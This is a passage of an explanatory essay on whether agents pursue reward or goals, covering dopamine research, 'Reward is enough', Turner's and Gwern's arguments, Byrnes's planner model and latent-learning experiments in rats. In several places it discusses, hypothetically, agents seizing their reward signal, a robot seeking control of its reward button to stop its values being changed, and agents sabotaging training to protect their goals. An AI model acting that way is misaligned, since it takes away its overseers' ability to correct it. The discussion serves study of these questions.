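| Expected juice fails to arrive | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | Dip |

The match impressed people because researchers had developed the formula to explain conditioning and train computer programs, without fitting it to dopamine recordings. Lecture slides such as McGill University's *What is Reinforcement Learning for?* (2024) still present the formula as a model of dopamine neurons.

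The formula also correctly predicted the results of harder tests, which Schultz (2010) reviews in *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk*. In one, experimenters add a second cue to a cue that already predicts the juice perfectly. The juice then causes no prediction error, so the second cue should gain no value, however often the monkey sees it. The neurons did not respond to that cue. When it appeared alone, their firing did not dip if no juice followed, and they fired a burst if juice did follow.

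The dopamine responses also tracked the monkeys' preferences. Judging by their choices, the monkeys valued juice after 4, 8 and 16 seconds about 25%, 50% and 75% less than juice after 2 seconds. Their dopamine responses to the cues fell in a similar way, although the amount of juice was the same. Schultz suggests that the neurons may therefore code subjective utility. This is about as close as the two accounts of motivation come to describing the same thing in a brain. But we cannot tell from recordings like these whether the signal creates the monkey's preference or reflects it.

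The evidence for pain is much weaker. In studies of awake animals, unpleasant events such as air puffs and shocks excited only 11% to 29% of dopamine neurons, while most of the others slowed down or did not respond. Air puffs also failed to produce the two-way error that juice produces. A neuron's firing rate cannot fall below zero, which leaves little room below the usual rate to signal how bad something is. So these neurons do not represent Bentham's pain and pleasure on a single scale, and if animals learn from pain in a comparable way, much of that learning must happen elsewhere in the brain. Some researchers now also doubt that dopamine carries a reward prediction error at all.

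### Desire as a disposition to learn

The philosopher Timothy Schroeder built a theory of desire on this neuroscience in his 2004 book *Three Faces of Desire*. Someone who wants their team to win will usually do what they can to help it, and will feel pleased if it wins. Schroeder adds that the win will act on them as a reward, by triggering a signal that changes what they have learned. Tan explains in *Can machines have desires?* that, on this theory, only this role as a reward makes something a desire. To desire something is to "constitute it as a reward", which means being disposed to produce this learning signal when one represents it as true. Action and pleasure are common effects of desire, but a desire can exist without them.

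Tan uses the philosopher Galen Strawson's Weather Watchers to separate desire from action. These imaginary creatures cannot move, but they hope for sunshine and dread storms. It seems natural to say that they want good weather, although they have no disposition to do anything about it.

Experimental evidence suggests that motivation can occur without pleasure. In a 1991 study by Lamb and colleagues, people with heroin addiction pressed a lever 3,000 times within 45 minutes to earn 3.75 milligrams of morphine, a dose they rated as worthless, but they would not do the same for salt water. Similarly, when Berridge and Valenstein electrically stimulated part of rats' brains, the rats ate eagerly without the tongue and paw movements that normally accompany enjoyment.

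The morphine study is good evidence that people can work for something without enjoying it. But it does not favour learning over action, because the only reason to think the small dose was a reward is that people worked for it. The Weather Watchers example supports Schroeder's theory only if we share the intuition about it, so the theory depends mostly on an argument about explanation. Chemists say that water is H₂O because its chemical structure explains why it is wet and clear, and Tan argues that the learning signal likewise explains why rewards please us and change what we do. In one rat experiment, stimulating the dopamine system after a tone made the auditory cortex better at processing that tone, and blocking dopamine receptors there prevented the change. This shows that dopamine can cause learning, but processing a tone better is very different from wanting something.

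On Schroeder's theory, a parent who wants a child to be safe wants exactly that. The learning signal makes this state of mind a desire, but it is not what the parent wants. So Schroeder can accept that people have terminal goals, whereas Bentham's theory implies that pleasure is what everyone really wants.

Schroeder would disagree with Yudkowsky about the AI in the dark room. That AI learns from the silence by Bayes' theorem, exactly as it would if it did not care about noise, so nothing it wants produces a learning signal. By his standard, it has no desires. Tan concludes that a simple reinforcement learning program could plausibly have desires, even without consciousness. It is hard to see what experiment could settle this, since both sides can agree on everything the two programs do and disagree only about which to describe as wanting something.

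### Reward is enough

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), a paper by Sutton and three other researchers at the AI company DeepMind, extended the view from motivation to intelligence as a whole. It proposed that perception, language, social intelligence and most other mental abilities exist to help an agent maximise reward. It argued against giving each ability its own objective, as engineers do when they train one system to label pictures and another to parse sentences.

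The paper's main example is a squirrel whose reward is the reduction of hunger. To stay fed, it has to recognise good nuts, handle them, plan where to bury them, remember where they are, and mislead other squirrels about the location. A single reward therefore requires many abilities and explains why the squirrel has them. In the paper's formal set-up, the agent is only the part of the squirrel that makes decisions. The squirrel's body belongs to the environment, so hunger and pain reach the agent from outside, just as the sight of a nut does.

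Silver and colleagues think the choice of reward may hardly matter if the world is complicated enough. They imagine an agent that receives +1 for every round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to understand tides, persuade people to help, invent quarrying tools and eventually run a company. Their real example is AlphaZero, a program that taught itself the board game Go. Its reward was 0 until the end of the game, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss, but it still discovered new openings and learned to play safe when ahead.

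The paper also argues that prediction cannot replace reward. An agent that predicts perfectly knows what will follow from each action, but it cannot choose between actions on the basis of predictions alone. That seems right, and it is probably the best argument for the view. However, a utility function over outcomes would also give the agent a basis for choosing. The argument establishes that an agent needs some standard of better and worse, but that standard need not be a signal that arrives after the agent acts.

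Slides from McGill University fairly describe "Reward is enough" as a thought experiment, since it reports no new results. The paper acknowledges that a newborn gazelle must know to flee from a lion before it has had a chance to learn, and does not guarantee that a reward-driven learner would acquire its abilities in a reasonable time.

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) turned the idea into a programme for building AI. They object to training systems on the opinions of human raters, who usually judge an answer without seeing what happens when someone acts on it. For example, a rater can judge whether a cake recipe looks good, but someone who has eaten the cake knows more about how good the recipe is. An agent trained on ratings also cannot find better strategies if its raters don't recognise them as better. Silver and Sutton want agents to learn from "grounded"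 rewards, which measure the consequences of their actions. Their long list of possible signals includes exam results, carbon dioxide levels, profit and "pleasure/pain".

Somebody has to choose among these signals. Silver and Sutton suggest a neural network that takes in the user's goal and outputs a reward. If the user asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps walked, then adjust the mixture according to how satisfied the user is. If a factory agent began to make too many paperclips, the network could respond to signs of human concern by changing the reward before the agent used up the Earth's resources, though they admit that this would not guarantee perfect alignment. In this design the reward comes second, because it is a means of getting a machine to serve a goal that a person already has.

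### Do language models have goals?

Large language models first learn to predict the next piece of a text. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton said that this is not "a substantive goal" because it does not change the world. He thinks the right thing to do is whatever brings reward, so a system without reward has no right or wrong thing to say. He said an animal's reward is avoiding pain and acquiring pleasure, and he would add a component for understanding its environment better.

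Patel objected that a model that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad seemed to have the goal of getting problems right. Sutton granted that in mathematics such systems "can have a goal to find the proof", but said that learning how the physical world works is different. This is a large concession, because developers now also use reinforcement learning to train language models for programming and many other tasks. By Sutton's standard, the claim that language models lack goals applies at most to models that have only learned to predict text.

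In a 2026 interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton put more emphasis on the fact that a language model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, do not change while people use it. That may well limit what these models can do, but it does not show that they lack goals, since a copy of AlphaZero with fixed weights still plays to win.

Another objection came from a reader in the discussion of *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*. The reader argued that if we remove reward from Sutton's picture and keep only the correction of wrong predictions, we still get intelligent systems that learn powerful abstractions. Sutton's own account of an agent partly supports this. When Patel asked how reward, which carries so little information, could teach a new employee everything about a job, Sutton answered that the agent also learns from all its other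 sensations. It builds its model of the world by acting and observing the results, and reward is only "a small, crucial part" of that model. This addresses Turing's worry about how little information rewards carry, but it also means that most of an agent's knowledge does not come from reward. Reward then has the narrower role of determining what the agent does with that knowledge.

### Is the thesis circular?

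In his TechTalks essay *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), Herbert Roitblat criticises the argument of *Reward is enough* as circular. The paper describes intelligence as the ability to achieve goals and measures success at this by reward. Saying that maximising reward produces intelligence is then like saying that opium makes people sleepy because it has a sleep-inducing power.

Silver and colleagues anticipated part of this. They agree that someone could trivially produce any behaviour by rewarding exactly that behaviour, but they claim something stronger, that an agent given a simple reward, such as one for collecting pebbles, would develop abilities that nobody rewarded directly. This claim is not circular, and an experiment could in principle support it. But they do not say how rich the environment has to be, so if such an agent never learned to talk, they could always say its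 environment was not rich enough.

Roitblat also objects that reward can only select among behaviours the learner already produces. A mouse thrown into a cave will not learn to fly and navigate by sonar like a bat, however large the reward. AlphaZero's designers gave it the rules of the game, a list of legal moves and a method for searching ahead, so reward was not enough even for Go. MuZero, a later DeepMind program, learned its own model of how its moves would change the game, which weakens the example. The general point still holds, because any learner needs some initial structure and a way to generate new behaviour.

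The TechTalks essay also compares the paper with behaviourism, the school of psychology that explained behaviour by stimuli and reinforcement. In 1957 its leading figure, B. F. Skinner, tried to explain language this way. The linguist Noam Chomsky replied in 1959 that if someone looks at a painting and says "Dutch", Skinner has to assume that some feature of the painting was present when a similar remark was rewarded. But the person might have said "crooked" or suggested lunch, and Skinner could explain each remark in a similar way afterwards without having predicted any of them. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, also denies that maximising reward explains language, knowledge or social intelligence. Silver and colleagues answer that reinforcement learning differs from behaviourism because it lets the agent build and use an internal state. Allowing an internal state removes one of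 behaviourism's restrictions, but it does not help identify the reward behind a particular remark.

In *Is Global Reinforcement Learning (RL) a Fantasy?*, Richard Loosemore, who works on AI and cognitive science, accepts that reinforcement learning works for small tasks with clear rewards but denies that it could control a whole mind. He argues that a student who solves an equation in the library did not find the right method at random and then repeat it because it had once felt good, and that a student who spends years in poverty at college cannot have learned to do so from the well-paid job that follows. Loosemore says that behaviourists dealt with such cases by adding mechanisms for memory and planning, until those mechanisms explained the behaviour by themselves and psychologists stopped mentioning reinforcement.

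Sutton addressed the problem of delay in the interview with Patel, using the example of a founder who spends ten years building a company in the hope of selling it. Each sign of progress raises the founder's estimate of eventual success, and that rise acts as a reward for the step that led to it. This explains how a distant reward can shape behaviour if the founder can already recognise progress. A first-time founder, or Loosemore's student, has never received the final reward, so they must have learned what counts as progress in another way, such as from other people or by reasoning.

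Loosemore also claimed that the computing power needed would grow exponentially. He thought that an artificial rat able to get by in the real world would need more than all the computers on the planet, and that learning to cook a meal would take a galaxy's worth. Later results count against this as a general claim about what reinforcement learning can do. Silver and Sutton report that AlphaProof, a DeepMind program, started from about 100,000 formal proofs by humans, generated a hundred million more through reinforcement learning, and reached medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad. The complaint about extra machinery remains more plausible, since today's reward-trained language models begin with an enormous amount of knowledge acquired by predicting human text.

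The usual reply to Loosemore is that he has mistaken a problem for a mechanism. Sutton and Barto's textbook defines reinforcement learning as the problem of acting so as to maximise reward, and counts any method that solves this problem well as a reinforcement learning method. Silver and colleagues compare this with mountain climbing, which can mean either the problem of getting up a peak or the ropes and techniques used to do it. The student in the library can therefore plan and reason as much as they like and still fit the definition. Loosemore was not persuaded, and asked why the final decision of such clever machinery should depend on maximising one number. The question is just as difficult for expected utility theory, which also compares every option on a single scale.

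The reply protects reinforcement learning from the charge that it treats people like rats, but it weakens the view that reward comes first. If any method counts as reinforcement learning, Yudkowsky's AI would be a reinforcement learner once someone scored it on loud noises, even though it works entirely by reasoning from a goal. To disagree with the goals view about what moves an agent, a reward theorist has to make a claim about mechanism, namely that a signal inside the agent shapes what it comes to want. The dopamine recordings bear on that claim. *Reward is enough* leaves it open, because it deliberately states its main hypothesis without assuming anything about how the agent works.

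## The view that reward trains an agent without becoming its goal

A reward signal can shape what an agent wants without itself becoming something the agent wants. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that agents usually won't end up wanting reward. He thinks reward strengthens some of the computations inside an agent, which then pursues whatever those computations were directed at, such as food or a tidy room. Turner says he still believed the opposite when he wrote his doctorate on the theory of reinforcement learning.

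Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it collects a lot of reward and reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. In his example, a reward optimiser would rather get the reward for eating pizza without eating any than eat the pizza and get no reward. The definition is about choices, so an agent can meet it without representing reward internally.

Turner predicts that deep reinforcement learning, in which the policy is a large neural network, will mostly not produce reward optimisers. He also thinks that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent", whereas designers tend to treat a reward function as a utility function that scores how good each outcome is. This second claim could be true even if the prediction is false, because reward might shape an agent into one that seeks reward.

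### One step of training

The mechanism is easiest to see in policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly. The simplest of them, REINFORCE, dates from 1992. After the agent takes action a in state s, REINFORCE changes the network's weights, written θ, by this rule:

θ ← θ + α(G − b)∇log π(a|s)

Here α is the learning rate, G is the return that followed the action, and b is a baseline, usually the return the learner expected. The last term is the direction in which to change the weights to make action a more probable in state s. The update makes the action more probable if the return exceeds the baseline and less probable if it falls short.

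Suppose a network has only two weights, z₁ and z₂, which are scores (called logits) for two actions. It picks the first action with probability e^z₁ / (e^z₁ + e^z₂). Both logits start at 0, so each action has a probability of 50%. The network happens to pick the first action and the reward is 1.

The slope of log π for the chosen action is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 with respect to its own logit and −0.5 with respect to the other. With α = 0.5 and b = 0, the first logit rises by 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.25 and the second falls by the same amount. The first action now has a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−0.5), or about 62%.

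Reward enters this calculation only as a multiplier. A reward of 2 would have moved each logit by 0.5, as if we had doubled the learning rate. A reward of −1 would have cut the first action's probability to 38%. Subtracting a baseline of 1 from the original reward would have left the logits unchanged. The network never receives the reward as an input. After training ends, it will keep favouring the first action even if nobody computes a reward.

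REINFORCE does maximise reward in the sense that its updates, on average, follow the slope of expected reward upward. In the example, if the second action gives no reward, the expected reward equals the probability of the first action, and its slope with respect to z₁ is 0.25. The update raises z₁ by 0.25 half the time and by 0 otherwise, so by 0.125 on average, which is the learning rate times the slope. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) explains that the policy-gradient methods developers now use to fine-tune pretrained models build on the same update.

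But this is a fact about the training procedure, and the trained network may work quite differently. The two-logit network has only a tendency to pick one action, which it acquired through past reward. It doesn't estimate reward or compare outcomes.

The formula also lends some support to Turner's claim that reward is not a kind of utility. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves that a policy-gradient learner can sometimes reach the best output sooner when its reward is inaccurate. Suppose three possible answers have true values of 1, 0.6 and 0, and an untrained network gives them with probabilities of 1%, 49% and 50%. With accurate rewards, the average update raises the logit of the mediocre answer about 21 times as fast as that of the best one, because the network produces the mediocre answer far more often. Soon the network gives the mediocre answer almost every time, so nearly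 every answer earns the same reward and learning almost stops.

If the designer gives the mediocre answer a reward of 0 instead of 0.6, its logit falls from the start while that of the best answer rises. This reward would be wrong about the mediocre answer as a utility function, but it trains the network better. Designers do something similar in reward shaping, where they add rewards for intermediate steps that they don't value in themselves.

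### What the reward strengthens

Turner's prediction depends on what is happening inside an agent when it receives reward. Someone who buys pizza with friends may have thought that the shop was nearby, that the evening would be fun, and that it was time to pay. When the taste triggers reward in the brain, a process called credit assignment identifies the thoughts and decisions that led to it and makes them more likely in similar situations. Few of these thoughts are about reward. If the person had instead been thinking "this pizza is going to be so rewarding", that thought would have grown stronger, and over time they might have come to care about reward for its own sake. Turner accepts that this can happen but sees no reason to expect it by default.

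He then imagines a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts trash in a can. The presses strengthen whatever in the network recognises trash and grabs it. Suppose the robot later works out that the button changes its network. Pressing the button would make it more likely to press again, but its training hasn't taught it to choose actions for that reason. It also has a reason to leave the button alone, because if it trained itself to press buttons, it would stop putting trash away. Yudkowsky made much the same argument about an AI that judges a broken goal system by its present goals.

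Quintin Pope, whom Turner credits with helping inspire the essay, added that the robot might want control of the button anyway, to stop anyone from changing its values. The robot would then be seeking power rather than reward, although the trainer might not notice the difference.

One objection to Turner is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, so it should produce agents that want reward. He answers that evolution selected animals for passing on their genes without producing animals that aim to pass on as many as possible. Selecting for reward also selects for everything that accompanies it. If an agent gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training equally favours wanting reward, the goal or red things. This answers the argument from selection well, but it is not very reassuring, because it gives us no more reason to expect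 the agent to want the goal than to want red things.

Another reply relies on theorems that guarantee that certain algorithms eventually find the policy with the most reward. Turner thinks the conditions of these theorems rarely hold outside simple problems. If they held for a person, and a very rewarding drug existed on the other side of the world, the person would eventually learn to travel there and take it. The guarantees typically require the learner to explore every option, and an agent that tried every action in the real world would soon die.

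The evidence from people fits Turner's view less well. He observes that most people don't try to stimulate their own reward circuits, and suggests this is because they have learned to care about other things, such as their dogs. But in a footnote he guesses that most people would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. If pleasure were the same as reward, this would make most people reward optimisers about pizza by his own definition. He doubts that the two are the same but says he does not know how they are related.

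Turner's argument is also weaker for language models. He assumed that an agent early in training would have no thoughts about reward to strengthen, but a language model learns a great deal about reward from text before anyone trains it with rewards. Turner said in 2022 that he had not analysed this case. In 2025 he wrote that training on human ratings may well strengthen such thoughts, and that the question is empirical.

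### Agents that plan

In a note added in September 2023, Turner said that the essay addresses model-free policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and its widely used descendant PPO. From the start, he had made one exception for AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable model of its world and takes the action with the highest predicted reward. He agreed that AIXI would seize control of its reward but doubted that any real system would come to resemble it.

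The pseudonymous writer Gwern thinks the excluded cases are the important ones, because a highly capable agent will plan. His main example is AlphaZero. To choose a move in Go, it searches a tree of possible continuations, uses its network to estimate the chance of winning from the positions it reaches, and passes those estimates back up the tree. If the search runs long enough, it reaches finished games, and actual wins and losses replace the estimates. Gwern therefore sees the network as a store of approximate search results and AlphaZero as a whole as a system that searches for reward. He points out that when such Go programs are ahead, they give up territory to make the win safer, which a program that had learned to value territory for its own sake would not do.

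Turner replied that AlphaZero's estimates come from a network that past rewards have shaped, and that AlphaZero plays extremely well even without the search. He would call such a system a reward optimiser only if most of its strength came from searching over the reward itself.

Each of them seems right about a different part of the game. Near the end, AlphaZero's search reaches finished games and uses their results directly, but in the opening it stops long before the end and relies on the network's learned estimates. If someone changed the scoring so that a loss earned +1, without retraining the network, AlphaZero should still play strong openings and then start trying to lose once its search could reach the end of the game. Ordinary Go cannot show whether the program is pursuing the win or the reward, because the two always coincide and no move can tamper with the score.

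Gwern also objects that Turner's claim can fail even for model-free methods, the only ones Turner applied it to. Suppose a network with no inputs chooses between two slot machines, of which only the left one pays. If we train it with REINFORCE, it learns to pick left. If we then stop training and swap the machines, it keeps picking left, as Turner would predict.

We give a second network a memory and its past rewards as input, then train it the same way while the machines occasionally swap. After training, its weights no longer change, but when the machines swap, it picks the wrong one perhaps five times and then switches. REINFORCE has produced a network that uses past rewards to predict where the next reward will be.

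The example shows that reward can become something close to a goal even under REINFORCE. For this to happen, the network must be able to see its rewards, and the source of reward must change often enough that tracking it increases reward. The two-logit example met neither condition. The slot-machine example also shows that we can infer little about an agent from whether the algorithm that trained it is model-free. The slot-machine network still does not meet Turner's definition of a reward optimiser, because it has no task apart from reward that it could give up.

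### Desires that reward keeps editing

Few people devote their lives to stimulating their own reward circuits, even though they plan, so Gwern's first objection ought to apply to them. Steven Byrnes's *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* explains this with a model of the brain in which one system proposes thoughts, including plans, and another has learned to estimate how good each thought is. Innate circuits supply the actual reward, which corrects those estimates afterwards. Byrnes writes in *Reward Function Design* that an agent planning ahead generally compares plans using the learned value function, not the true reward function.

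Byrnes gives the example of cocaine, which he has never taken. He knows that it would produce intense feelings, but the thought of taking it doesn't appeal to him. Suppose someone has learned to estimate the value of an evening walk at 2 and cocaine at 0, although the drug would trigger a reward of 10. They can know about the 10 and still choose the walk, because their choice depends on the learned estimates. After one dose, a learning rate of 0.5 raises the estimate for cocaine to 5, so they would now choose it over the walk. This fits the fact that people become addicted by taking cocaine, not by reading about it.

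At any given moment, the planner acts on something like a utility function, which reward keeps changing. Like Yudkowsky's AI, it judges possible futures by its present standards, so it has no reason to tamper with those standards. It can therefore reason from its goals as that AI does, even though those goals came from reward.

The same account explains when a person comes to want reward itself. They must have a concept of it, such as "feeling good", and credit assignment must attach value to that concept. Byrnes gives two reasons why this happens only to a limited extent:

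- **Timing.** Credit goes mostly to whatever was in mind just before the reward, which is more likely to be the candy than the signal in the brain.
- **Order of learning.** A child learns early that candy predicts a pleasant signal. By the time they learn about the brain, candy already predicts the reward, so no prediction error remains to give value to the idea of a brain signal. Schultz's monkeys learned nothing about a second cue for the same reason.

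Byrnes therefore expects most people to have a weak drive to feel good, which competes with their other desires. For this drive to displace all the others, credit assignment would have to attach value to feeling good and never to anything else.

Anyone building such a planner has to let reward edit the estimates enough to give the agent its goals. But if the estimates ever matched reward perfectly, the agent would want to take over its own reward signal. The agent might also foresee the editing and sabotage it to protect the goals it already has.

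The words "something like" a utility function matter too, because Byrnes thinks people value thoughts rather than outcomes as such. He imagines a choice between five lovely plates, the same five plus ten ugly ones, and five passable plates. Someone might prefer the fifteen plates to the five lovely ones because there are more of them, but prefer the passable plates to the fifteen, and the lovely plates to the passable ones, because they are nicer on average. These preferences form a cycle, like the pizza customer's, because the person's attention shifts from the extra plates to how nice the plates are. Nobody seems to have run this exact experiment, but if he is right, even a person's desires at a single moment may not be a utility function over outcomes.

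### Reward as evidence

Byrnes's account of how reward changes the learned estimates leaves open what they are estimates of. The textbook answer is future reward. The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2026) gave a different answer in *Evidentialism about Reward*, a talk at UMass Amherst's *The First Philosophy and Reinforcement Learning Symposium*. He proposed that they are estimates of a quantity called basic value, and that reward signals are evidence of how much of it something has.

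He starts by noting that reward in reinforcement learning both updates the agent's estimates and defines what the agent is trying to maximise. In animals, nothing seems suited to both roles. Innate signals from food, sex and injury are simple enough to drive learning. But if they were also what people pursue, love and science would be mere means to more of those signals, and the ideal life would be spent pressing a button that produced them. Learned goals, such as proving a theorem or seeing one's children flourish, are more plausible as things people pursue. But this leaves open how people acquire those goals, and if they learn them, something must already have been guiding that learning.

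De Font-Reaulx separates the signal that trains an agent from the agent's goal, and compares this to vision. A pattern of light on the retina helps us judge how far away an object is, but the judgement is about the distance, not the retina. Similarly, a pleasant taste raises our estimate of how good a food is. A 2024 forum post, *We Don’t Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*, had offered a similar account. Someone who tries escamoles (edible ant larvae) for the first time and enjoys them learns that escamoles are good, much as they would learn any other fact.

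In the formal version, a parameter θ (not the network weights from before) determines the basic value of each step, and the agent never observes it directly. The agent starts with probabilities over the possible values of θ, updates them by Bayes' theorem after each signal, and chooses actions by their expected value. Standard reinforcement learning is the special case in which the signal is perfectly accurate and the agent knows that it is.

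An example shows why such an agent would not wirehead. Suppose it is 50% confident that a food is good, and that good food tastes pleasant 80% of the time and bad food 20% of the time. After a pleasant taste, its confidence rises to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 80%. But if the agent knows it has taken a drug that makes everything taste pleasant, a pleasant taste is equally likely whether the food is good or bad, so its confidence stays at 50%. The agent would learn nothing from producing the signal artificially and would get no closer to what it wants. De Font-Reaulx compares this with an optical illusion, which we can discount once we know how it works. Facts can also change an estimate without any new reward, as when someone wants a doughnut less after reading that it has 600 calories.

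He shows that the idea doesn't require Bayesian reasoning. An agent can use the ordinary prediction-error rule with the signal in place of r, and in simple settings its estimates will converge on true basic value if the signal is right on average. If basic value is healthy eating but the signal tracks sugar, the estimates will not converge on basic value.

However, this simpler learner is no longer protected against wireheading. The prediction-error rule responds to every signal in the same way, so an artificial signal raises the estimate as much as a real one, and the learner behaves exactly like one that seeks the signal. The theory and the textbook view make different predictions only for an agent that can reason about where its signals come from. People can do that to some extent, as the doughnut example suggests, but Byrnes's planner could lose interest in the doughnut too.

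The Bayesian agent also needs to know that good food tastes pleasant 80% of the time, and it cannot learn this by eating, because it never observes goodness directly. In the abstract of his dissertation, *The Pursuit of Value*, de Font-Reaulx suggests that evolution has tuned our minds to interpret such signals in ways that steer us towards what is good for us. This is plausible, but it means evolution has to supply much of the goal, as a programmer supplied the 100 for Yudkowsky's AI.

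One might also doubt that basic value exists. De Font-Reaulx replies that the theory needs only a mind that represents it. He imagines Kurt, whose every action aims at holiness, and says that we could fully explain Kurt's behaviour even if nothing is holy. Byrnes is unconvinced for another reason. He defines the reward function as whatever plays that role in a given algorithm, and asks what sort of agent the algorithm produces. He thinks that people's feelings about their own innate drives fit neither the textbook reading nor the evidential one.

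### When reward and task come apart

As long as the trash robot gets reward only for putting trash away, all these accounts predict the same behaviour. Their predictions differ if the robot learns of a button that gives reward whether or not it puts trash away, or if the trainer stops rewarding it for its work.

| Account | The robot learns about the button | The reward for trash stops |
|---|---|---|
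| Turner: reward strengthened the habit of putting trash away | Has no desire to press it for the reward | Carries on, unless further training weakens the habit |
| Gwern: the robot searches for reward | Presses it as soon as the search finds that plan | Stops once it predicts no more reward |
| Byrnes: learned estimates decide | Feels little pull until it has tried the button | Carries on at first, then loses interest |
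| De Font-Reaulx: reward is evidence | Leaves it alone, knowing that the signal would be false | Carries on if it knows why the reward stopped |

The most informative test therefore uses an agent that knows about the button but has never pressed it, since only an agent that seeks reward should go straight to it. Once the robot has pressed the button by accident during training, Turner too expects it to press more often, because the update strengthens pressing like any other rewarded action. He advises keeping the button out of reach until the robot can foresee how pressing it would affect the robot itself. Byrnes would likewise expect a growing desire to press, which would compete with the robot's other desires. De Font-Reaulx's agent should still resist if it can reason about the signal. Posting as paul dfr, he also argued that an agent unsure whether its signals are accurate should avoid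 irreversible actions, in case it later finds that it was wrong about what has value.

The robot's behavior after the reward stops also depends on details of the algorithm. In the policy-gradient formula, if the baseline b and the return are both 0, the update is zero, so the robot keeps its habit indefinitely even while training continues. If the baseline is 1, because the robot has come to expect a reward of 1, each unrewarded piece of trash makes the robot a little less likely to repeat the habit.

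On Turner's account, the robot might also want neither the reward nor the task. If all the trash in training came in red bags, the robot may have learned to put red bags in the can. A trainer who checked only whether it ignored the button would conclude that it cared about trash, and might not discover the mistake until it threw away a red bag of laundry.

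## Does conditioning depend on reward and aversion?

The trash robot learned about trash because its trainer rewarded it, but animals also learn about their surroundings when nobody rewards or hurts them. This counts against the idea that everything an animal knows depends on reward and pain, though the animal may still need reward to decide how to use what it knows. Ordinary conditioning experiments cannot separate learning from acting, because the experimenter delivers food or shock on every trial and judges learning by the animal's behaviour.

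Researchers have therefore removed the food or shock, or replaced it by stimulating the neurons that normally respond to it. These methods separate the event from the signal, but they reveal little about the feeling, because nobody knows whether a rat feels pleasure or pain when its neurons are stimulated.

### Mazes without food

In 1929 the psychologist Hugh Blodgett ran hungry rats once a day through a maze with six choice points. Some rats found food at the end of the maze every day and took fewer and fewer wrong turns. Others found no food there for the first six days, eating in their home cages a couple of hours after each run, and improved very little. On the seventh day they found food there too, and from the next day their errors dropped steeply.

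Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik repeated the experiment in 1930 with 14 choice points, introduced food on the 11th day, and found the same sudden drop. Rats that had food from the start needed many days to learn the 14 correct turns, so these rats could hardly have learned them from one meal. They must have learned much of the layout while running without food, and the food then gave them a reason to use what they had learned. Psychologists call this latent learning. Thorndike's law of effect does not predict it, because nothing satisfying seems to have followed the correct turns before the food was introduced.

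Defenders of the law of effect replied that something satisfying did follow the runs without food. The experimenter lifted each rat out at the end of the maze and returned it to its home cage, where it soon ate, so leaving the maze may have been a faint reward. Tolman and Honzik also had a group that never found food in the maze, and these rats made somewhat fewer errors over time, as we would expect if leaving was rewarding. Clark Hull, the leading reinforcement theorist of the period, eventually proposed that the size of a reward affects how vigorously an animal uses a habit, but not how strongly it forms the habit. On this view, a faint reward could be enough for the rats to learn the maze, and food would then make them use what they had learned.

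This reply is hard to rule out, since every run through a maze has to end somehow. But if a trip home teaches a rat as much as a meal does, the amount of reward has almost nothing to do with how much the rat learns, and mainly explains what the rat does. A better test needs a kind of learning that a faint reward could not easily produce.

### Links between neutral cues

Wilfred Brogden reported such a test in 1939. He presented a bell and a light together to dogs 200 times. Then he paired one of the two stimuli with a shock to the paw until the dogs lifted the leg in response to it. When he presented the other stimulus, which had never been paired with a shock, the dogs often lifted the leg for that too. A faint reward during the first phase does not explain this well, because the dogs were not yet lifting the leg, so there was no such response to strengthen.

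The procedure is now called sensory preconditioning, and most laboratories use food instead of shock. A light comes on before a tone, and on later days the tone comes before food. When the experimenter finally presents the light alone, rats go to where the food arrives. Seitz, Blaisdell and Sharpe (2021), in *Higher-Order Conditioning and Dopamine*, note that humans and even insects make the same kind of link.

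The reward prediction error formula doesn't predict this. When the tone follows the light in the first phase, there is no reward and neither cue has any value, so the error is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0. A learner that changes only its values would learn nothing from this, so it would have no link between the light and the tone to use when the tone later came to predict food.

What the rats learn depends on the order of training. If the tone comes before food first and the light comes before the tone afterwards, the light also ends up producing a response. But Seitz and colleagues describe two findings that suggest the learning is different:

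- Suppose the experimenter finishes the training and then presents the tone alone until the animal stops responding to it. In sensory preconditioning, the animal stops responding to the light as well. When the tone–food training came first, it usually continues to respond to the light.
- If the experimenter makes the food unattractive, for example by pairing it with illness, animals also respond less to a preconditioned light. When the tone–food training came first, they continue to respond to the light.

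The simplest explanation is that a preconditioned animal reasons from light to tone to food, so losing either association stops the response. If the tone already has value when the light is paired with it, the light can acquire some of that value directly through prediction errors, and the response to the light no longer depends on the tone.

In another test, rats press a lever to switch on a tone that has come before food, but not to switch on a preconditioned light. *Preconditioned cues have no value* concludes that such cues have no stored value of their own. The lever test cannot exclude a very small value, which a sound or light might have just from being new and mildly interesting, but a value too small to make a rat press a lever would not explain why it goes looking for food.

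So animals can learn that one thing follows another when neither is good or bad for them, but repetition alone isn't enough. Sharpe, Chang and colleagues (2017), in *Dopamine transients are sufficient and necessary for acquisition of model-based associations*, first taught rats that a cue came before a tone. They then added a second cue alongside the first, still followed by the tone. The rats learned nothing about the second cue, because the tone was no longer a surprise. Yudkowsky's AI in the dark room also learned when what happened didn't match its prediction, although it wanted the noise and these rats had no reason to want the tone.

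### Dopamine bursts without reward

If surprise drives learning about neutral cues, the brain needs a signal for surprise. Dopamine seemed unlikely to be that signal, because Schultz, Dayan and Montague had found in 1997 that it tracks errors in predicting reward. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* reports that 55 to 80% of the neurons recorded in those experiments did this. Researchers test what a burst of firing does by giving chosen neurons a gene that makes them respond to light, then using a laser to make them fire at a particular moment.

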